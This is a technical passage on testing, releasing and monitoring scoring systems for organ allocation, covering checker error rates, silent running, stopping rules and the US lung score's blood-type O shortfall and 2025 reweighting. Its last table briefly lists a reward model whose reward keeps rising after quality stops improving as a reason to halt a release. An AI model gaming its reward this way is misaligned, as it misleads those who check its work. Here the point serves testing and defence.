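TR 5469 suggests a simple supervisor that can override unsafe decisions. In the version that Salako and Muhammad describe for driverless cars, the supervisor approves the main system's plan, rejects it or switches to a basic backup manoeuvre that minimises risk. If the learned weights are wrong in one case in 1,000 and the supervisor misses one wrong decision in 100, one case in 100,000 ends in failure. Testing the two parts separately takes 3,294 cases (2,995 + 299), compared with 299,572 for the whole system, although the joint confidence may drop to 90 percent.

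The 299 cases for the checker must all be wrong decisions. At an error rate of one in 1,000, collecting that many real ones would take about 299,000 cases, nearly as many as testing the whole system. The tester would have to plant artificial errors instead and assume that the checker misses real ones no more often. Suppose a tenth of all cases are hard, the weights go wrong only on those, and the checker misses 10 percent of errors on hard cases and none on easy ones. If the tester spreads the planted errors evenly across all cases, the checker will miss 1 percent of them but 10 percent of the real ones, and the system will fail ten times as often as the tester calculated.

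Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish that failures are independent at very low rates. The hospital's weights and its checker would also read the same patient record, so one mislabelled blood sample could cause errors in both. The problem is smaller if a failure means a breach of a written rule, because the checker can then enforce that rule directly. The remaining failures would come from incorrect records, faulty code and the backup's decisions.

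The hospital can also use the weights to decide fewer cases. Suppose it accepts one serious failure in 10,000 decisions, and a fixed rule decides nine cases out of ten. The weights can then fail in at most one of every 1,000 remaining cases, and showing that they meet this limit takes 2,995 test cases instead of 29,956. The test cases must all be of the kind the fixed rule leaves open, and the calculation assumes that the fixed rule never causes a serious failure.

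### Referring close cases to people

Pan and colleagues count a case as a success when the system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the case to a person. By this definition, a system that referred every case would never fail, so the hospital must also report how many cases the system refers and how well people decide them.

Referring cases with a narrow gap between scores helps only if those cases are the most likely to go wrong. The hospital can test this by using the AUC to measure how well confidence separates successes from failures, as Rabanser and colleagues do for AI agents. A value of 0.5 would mean that referring the least confident cases is no better than referring cases at random. Even when the value is high, some confident mistakes remain. For example, the pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as protective could have given an asthmatic patient a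 score far from the cut-off when it sent them home.

The other assumption is that people decide the referred cases better than the score does. Suppose the score gets 20 of 10,000 decisions wrong, 18 of them among the 1,000 closest decisions. Referring those 1,000 leaves two mistakes in the other 9,000, but the hospital gains only if people get fewer than 18 of the referred cases wrong. One doctor who gives her settled answer 86 percent of the time would get about 140 wrong. Ten such doctors deciding by majority vote would get about four wrong, assuming they share the same settled answers, lapse independently and break ties with a coin toss. The hospital would have to consult all ten before the organ deteriorates.

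## Releasing, monitoring and changing the weights

No practical test can rule out every rare failure or show how doctors will behave once a score determines who gets an organ. The hospital should therefore start using the score for decisions in stages, keep checking it during use and be ready to withdraw it.

### From test results to use

The easiest first stage uses past decisions. In a *match-run analysis*, analysts take the waiting list as it stood when each past organ arrived and reorder it under the new score. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes such an analysis of 45,530 donor hearts for a proposed US heart score. Under the new score, 67 percent of the actual recipients would have ranked lower. The patients it ranked first had a six-week death rate of 15.7 percent without a transplant, compared with 11.2 percent for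 those the current system ranked first. One of the researchers takes this as strong evidence that the score would save more lives, but that also depends on how well these sicker patients do after surgery, which analysts can't learn from a reordered list.

The next stage is *silent running*. The software scores every new offer, but doctors decide as before without seeing the scores. This tests the score on live records, which may arrive late or incomplete. Suppose the score picks a different patient from the doctors in 40 of 400 offers, and a panel reviews those 40 without knowing which choice came from the score. If the panel prefers the score's choice in 26 of them, that is fairly good evidence for the score, because a panel choosing at random would pick it 26 or more times only about 4 percent of the time.

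Silent running can't show how doctors adapt to the score. For that the hospital needs a *limited release*, in which the score decides only some cases. The hospital could start with offers where one patient leads by a wide margin, and leave pairs like P and Q to doctors. If several hospitals take part, they can switch to the score in random order, so that each month some use it and others don't. This is harder with a shared national list, because one region's rule affects which organs are left for other regions. The US lung score and the UK liver score each began nationwide on a single day, so the main comparison was with the period before.

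Before the limited release, the hospital should write down which results will lead it to stop the release. It should also name one person who can suspend the score at any hour without calling a committee. The previous rule has to stay installed so that suspending the score doesn't halt transplants.

Patients and doctors also need a way to challenge a single decision. If the hospital stores every patient's inputs and scores, along with the weights and software version, a reviewer can recompute the result. Correcting P's urgency from 0.80 to 0.83, for example, raises P's score from 0.57 to 0.585, which is higher than Q's 0.58. Someone on duty has to correct such errors before the organ deteriorates, while complaints about the weights themselves can wait for a committee.

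In US lung allocation, a hospital that thinks the score undervalues a patient can ask a review board for an exception. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that 16 candidates obtained exceptions for biological disadvantages in the score's first five months. The monitoring team should sort exception requests by reason, because many for the same reason suggest a fault in the weights.

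### What to monitor

Changes in the inputs give the earliest warning. The team should track each criterion's average, spread and share of missing values. If the average urgency rises from 0.55 to 0.65 in a month but patients die no more often, doctors have probably changed how they record urgency.

Trade-off rates can drift in practice even when the official weights stay fixed. The team can fit a logit model to actual organ allocations and compare its rates with the official ones. If the official rate between urgency and benefit is 1.67 but the fitted rate is 1.3, staff may be departing from the score in a consistent direction.

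*Overrides* are decisions in which staff depart from the ranking. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs US organ allocation, calls them allocation out of sequence. They affected about 15 percent of lungs in 2024, according to a federal official quoted in the minutes of OPTN's lung committee (OPTN, 2025). A high rate can mean that staff are breaking a sound rule or that the rule is impractical. One committee member calculated that under the response deadlines, working through the first 20 candidates could take at least 11 hours.

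*Outcomes by group* include offers, transplants, deaths and how sick patients are when they receive an organ. Sickness at transplant matters because a group may lose access without more of its patients dying. An analyst from the national transplant registry told the committee that patients who wait longer may still get a transplant, but in much worse condition.

Some outcomes arrive too late to guide early decisions. The US network learns of removals from the list almost immediately and of deaths within 30 days. But the lung score also counts expected survival over the five years after a transplant. The first transplants under the score took place in March 2023, so nobody can fully check its survival predictions before March 2028. The network has already changed the score twice.

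### How long harm takes to detect

Suppose a group normally receives a share p₀ of the organs, and the hospital wants to notice a fall to p₁. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall after

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

decisions. For a fall from 45 to 40 percent, this gives (0.818 + 0.412)/0.05 ≈ 24.6, which squared is about 606. The stopping rule would be to suspend the score if the group receives 252 or fewer of 606 organs.

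| Fall in the group's share | Decisions needed | US lung transplants, at about eight a day | A hospital with 100 transplants a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.8% to 35.4% | 138 | 17 days | 17 months |
| 45% to 40% | 606 | 74 days | 6 years |
| 45% to 43% | 3,813 | 15 months | 38 years |

A single hospital therefore can't rely on its own results to find moderate harm and should pool them with those of other hospitals. These figures also assume the hospital knows the normal share exactly. If it estimates the share from an earlier period of equal length, it needs about 1,210 decisions in each period to detect the fall from 45 to 40 percent.

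A team that checks monthly runs twelve tests a year. To keep the yearly risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, it would have to run each test at a significance level of about 0.4 percent, which makes real harm slower to detect.

### The US lung score and blood type O

The US began ranking lung transplant candidates by the *Composite Allocation Score* on 9 March 2023. Swanner gives the original weights, and OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives those in force since May 2026.

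| Criterion | 2023 weight | 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list, one year | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant, five years | 25 | 23.61 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Earlier living donation | 5 | 4.72 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies against donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency (distance) | 10 | 15 |

People with blood type O can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The previous system generally put patients with the donor's own blood type first. The new score replaced that rule with points for patients who are hard to match.

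Before the launch, *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system on US lung transplantation* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) simulated the change and predicted that type O patients' share of transplants would rise from 45.6 to about 51 percent. The lung committee therefore saw no need to give these patients more points.

The first three-month monitoring report, in July 2023, showed the opposite. Transplants for type O patients had fallen from 308 to 276 while those for every other type had risen, so type O's share of transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 percent. That drop is about four standard errors, far more than chance would explain. Type O patients still made up about half of the list, but the share of type O lungs that went to them fell from 86.3 to 67.5 percent.

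The registry's analysts traced the wrong prediction to their simulator, which had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The extra type O transplants it predicted included many that surgeons would never perform. The analysts would have found the error before launch if they had checked that no simulated patient received an incompatible organ.

The scale for blood type made matters worse. Although the criterion had a weight of 5, its points depended on the share u of donors incompatible with the patient:

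points = 5 · (100^u − 1)/99

For type O, u is 0.50, which gives only 0.455 points. No blood type is incompatible with every donor, so nobody could get close to the full 5 points.

On 27 September 2023 the network changed the scale for blood type but kept the weight at 5, so the list of weights did not show the change. Type O patients then received all 5 points, type B 2.24 and type A 0.30. Type O's lead over type A rose from 0.41 to 4.70 points, or from 1.6 to 18.8 percent of the range for waiting-list survival.

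The correction came 202 days after launch and 76 days after the monitoring report, a period that included two weeks for public comment. By the calculation above, 138 transplants would probably have been enough to detect a fall of this size. The network would have reached that number in less than three weeks, so an earlier scheduled check could have led to a correction months sooner.

### Did the correction work?

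Weiss and Weibel (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution*, compared three periods of about 90 days.

| Type O patients | Before the score (from December 2022) | Original scale (from late June 2023) | Corrected scale (from late September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all transplants | 45.9% | 43.5% | 48.3% |
| Share of all candidates | 50.3% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| Share of type O lungs received | 86.4% | 76.6% | 88.8% |
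| Transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting | 255 | 216 | 243 |
| Median days to transplant | 52 | 53 | 53 |

The third row is the best evidence that the correction worked, because it doesn't depend on how many donors of each type there were. The rise from 76.6 to 88.8 percent is almost five standard errors. The rise in the transplant rate from 216 to 243 is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

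The correction does not account for the whole recovery. Type O's share had already risen from 35.4 percent in the first three months to 43.5 percent just before the correction, which is 8.1 of the 12.9 points it eventually regained. Monthly transplants for type O patients rose from 85 in the first full month to 114 in the last month before the correction, then averaged 119 in the three months after it.

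A likely reason for the early recovery is that type O patients grew sicker as they waited and so received more urgency points. Swanner reports that they had more of these points at transplant than other patients, although the groups did not differ significantly when they joined the list. A group's share can therefore return to normal because its members have become sicker.

Type O patients were also still underrepresented. They received 48.3 percent of transplants but held 57.0 percent of the places on the list, a ratio of 0.85, compared with 0.91 before the score began. Weiss and Weibel caution that they took their data only a month after the period ended, before all hospitals had to report.

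### The emergency reweighting of 2025

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the new score. Officials at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, doubted that the score alone explained the improvement. They were more concerned about lungs being allocated out of sequence, which had become more common after the score took effect.

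The score had complicated lung placement. The number of hospitals on each list of offers had risen by 50 percent, according to OPTN (2025), and the median distance between donor and patient had grown from about 200 to 359 nautical miles. HRSA argued that out-of-sequence placements had affected about 90 percent of waiting patients and exposed the network to lawsuits. Giving nearby patients more points would shorten journeys and put fewer hospitals at the top of each list. Officials hoped these changes would improve compliance.

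The lung committee had less than two weeks to model the options. In simulations, raising efficiency to 15 points with a steeper distance scale cut the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and the number of hospitals in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error. But out-of-sequence placements were already falling, and all 12 members who voted on 17 November 2025 preferred to keep the weights unchanged and continue monitoring. Asked for a fallback, nine chose the 15-point option and three abstained.

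Three days later, the board adopted that fallback as an emergency action by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). Some members wondered whether the recent improvement would last once the extra scrutiny ended. The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and expires after 12 months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

### What the new weights change

Raising efficiency from 10 to 15 points leaves 85 points for everything else instead of 90, so the network multiplied every other weight by 85/90 ≈ 0.944. Their trade-off rates with one another stay the same. Being under 18, for example, still has 0.8 times the weight of waiting-list survival. The rate between efficiency and waiting-list survival changes from

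10/25 = 0.40 to 15/23.61 ≈ 0.635

Previously, a patient's lead of 0.2 on the waiting-list scale could offset a deficit of 0.5 on the efficiency scale. With the new weights, it offsets only 0.31. Blood type, height and every other criterion also count for less relative to distance, in the same proportion. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* reports that the network also scaled down the points for approved exceptions.

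The network also replaced the two old distance scales with a single one that falls more steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, so the weights alone don't show the full effect. In an invented example, a nearby patient scores 1 on both the old and new scales, while a distant one scores 0.6 on the old and 0.4 on the new.

| | Distant patient's deficit in points | Lead in waiting-list survival needed to offset it |
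|---|---|---|
| Old weights, old scale | 4 | 0.16 |
| New weights, old scale | 6 | 0.25 |
| New weights, new scale | 9 | 0.38 |

In this example, changing the weights alone raises the required lead by 59 percent, but the two changes together raise it by 138 percent. The hospital should therefore state any reweighting in real units, such as miles per percentage point of survival.

### The objections of 2026

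The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, objects that the board overrode its own experts, asked for no public comment beforehand and accepted a higher risk of death for patients who are hard to match. Fourteen directors of lung programmes in California and Washington wrote in June that the change would hurt patients far from the middle of the country. They cited a study that covered 3,917 candidates at 61 hospitals, according to RT Magazine. The directors say West Coast hospitals already had about 30 percent fewer donors available to them than those in the Midwest, after adjustment, and that the new rules more than double the gap between the best- and worst-placed hospitals. They also say that availability falls in every region, but new weights don't reduce the number of donor lungs, so lower availability everywhere can't mean fewer transplants everywhere.

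Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member institution of the network, criticised the change in May in a comment on OPTN's *Update*. He pointed out that nobody had modelled the combined effect of the three changes to blood-type priority since 2023, and that a six-month delay suggested there had been no emergency. The dates support his second point, since the network waited 168 days to apply the change, twelve times as long as the comment period it had allowed in 2023.

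In June, Sinha partly changed his mind. He now thought that more weight on distance might reduce the reward for listing patients only when they are extremely ill. This is speculative but testable. If he is right, patients should be less sick at transplant, and deaths on the waiting list should not rise.

Monitoring can't settle the dispute about deaths quickly. An HRSA official expected data on the effect of a change within about two months. In the periods that Weiss and Weibel studied, about 45 patients died or became too sick for a transplant every 90 days, or about 30 every two months. With so few cases, a test with 80 percent power could detect a rise only if it was about 50 percent or more.

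The likely effect is far smaller. In the simulation by Valapour and colleagues, deaths over two years rose 3.5 percent, from 260 to 269, when efficiency went from 10 to 15 points. Detecting an increase of that size would take about 28 years. The simulation isn't a forecast of the 2026 change, because it took the five points only from the two survival criteria, kept the old distance scale and came from the registry's earlier simulator. But it shows that seeing no harm after 12 months would be weak evidence of safety.

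The effect on compliance will also be hard to judge, because out-of-sequence placements were already falling back toward the level they were at before the score began. A further decline after May 2026 may not be due to the new weights. A November 2025 action plan (OPTN, 2025) had described the increase as a short-term trial, which would have needed a comparison group or at least a target set in advance. The board's resolution sets an expiry date but doesn't specify how much harm would end the change sooner.

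### An untested change to the UK liver scheme

A software update can alter decisions even when nobody intends to change the weights. On 11 September 2019, the UK introduced new rules for offering kidneys and pancreases. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the liver scheme also changed at the same time, in an unexpected and untested way that affected how many patients appeared on its lists for named offers. The change stayed in place until 19 September. At the scheme's average rate, about 18 livers from brain-dead donors would have been offered in those eight days.

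Rerunning old cases guards against this. The hospital keeps a file of test cases with their correct scores and rankings, and runs them through the updated software before each release. An update to the kidney rules should leave every liver result unchanged, so a single difference is enough to stop the release. Even if the 2019 fault had altered only one list in ten, a test on 29 stored lists would have had a 95 percent chance of revealing it.

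The file should contain the committee's paired cases, the stress tests, close pairs such as P and Q, and every failure found in use. After 2023, for example, a file for the US lung simulator should include a type A donor and a type O patient who must never match.

### What the 90-month review found

The liver scheme's review, published in October 2025, covers everything since its launch. Besides deaths on the waiting list, which showed no clear lasting improvement, it reports:

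- *Access.* Between 59 and 74 percent of patients received a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year. For those who joined in 2023/24, the figure was 61 percent.
- *Survival.* One-year survival after a transplant did not differ significantly between the periods before and after the launch.
- *Recipients.* The mix of ages and diseases among recipients varied between years by more than chance would explain.
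- *Refusals.* The median patient who received named offers had two, but 69 patients had 11 or more, and one had 34.

Repeated refusals are a form of override. They may mean that the score is too high for some combinations of donor and patient, or that a few patients need unusual livers. Someone should review these 69 cases individually. The results for access and survival are harder to attribute to the score, because only 35 percent of offers went to named patients.

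Monitoring also led to changes in the weights. After the October 2022 update, being in hospital counted as a significant predictor for patients without cancer. In May 2023, after discussions in the monitoring committee, NHS Blood and Transplant set that factor to zero. Removing a factor by hand can distort the score, because the other coefficients were fitted with that factor included. If patients in hospital also have worse blood results, the hospital factor accounted for part of their risk, and the score will underestimate that risk unless the team refits the other coefficients. The patient groups represented by PSC Support want the monitoring committee to continue, with patients among its members.

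### Which tests to repeat after a change

A team can't repeat every test after every small update, but it should decide in advance which changes require which tests. If regulators have authorised a plan for changes, the team also has to check that the new version stays within it. If a change alters scores, the team should also rerun the stored cases and explain each difference.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Reason to stop the release |
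|---|---|---|
| Software update that should not affect the score | All stored cases | Any difference in a score or ranking |
| New scale or unit for a criterion | Sweeps, trade-off rates in real units, match-run analysis | A rate outside the committee's limits |
| Weights changed by a committee | The same tests, plus a simulation over several years with results by group, then silent running | Harm to a group beyond the agreed limit |
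| Criterion added, removed or set to zero | Refitting of the other weights, held-out validation, paired-case tests | Lower accuracy or a new reversal |
| Weights refitted to new data | Every test, including the flip rate, with the count of failure-free cases restarted at zero | Failure of any test, or more changed decisions than agreed |
| New laboratory method or record system | Missing and wrong inputs, invariance tests, comparison of old and new values for the same patients | A different score for the same state of health |
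| New hospital or group of patients | External validation, error rates by group | An error rate above the limit in the new group |
| New version, prompt or reasoning setting of a language model | Repeated choices, changes of order and format, refitting of the inferred weights | A different order of priorities |
| New version of a reward model | Paired answers, then a trial training run with an independent measure of quality | Reward that keeps rising after quality stops improving |
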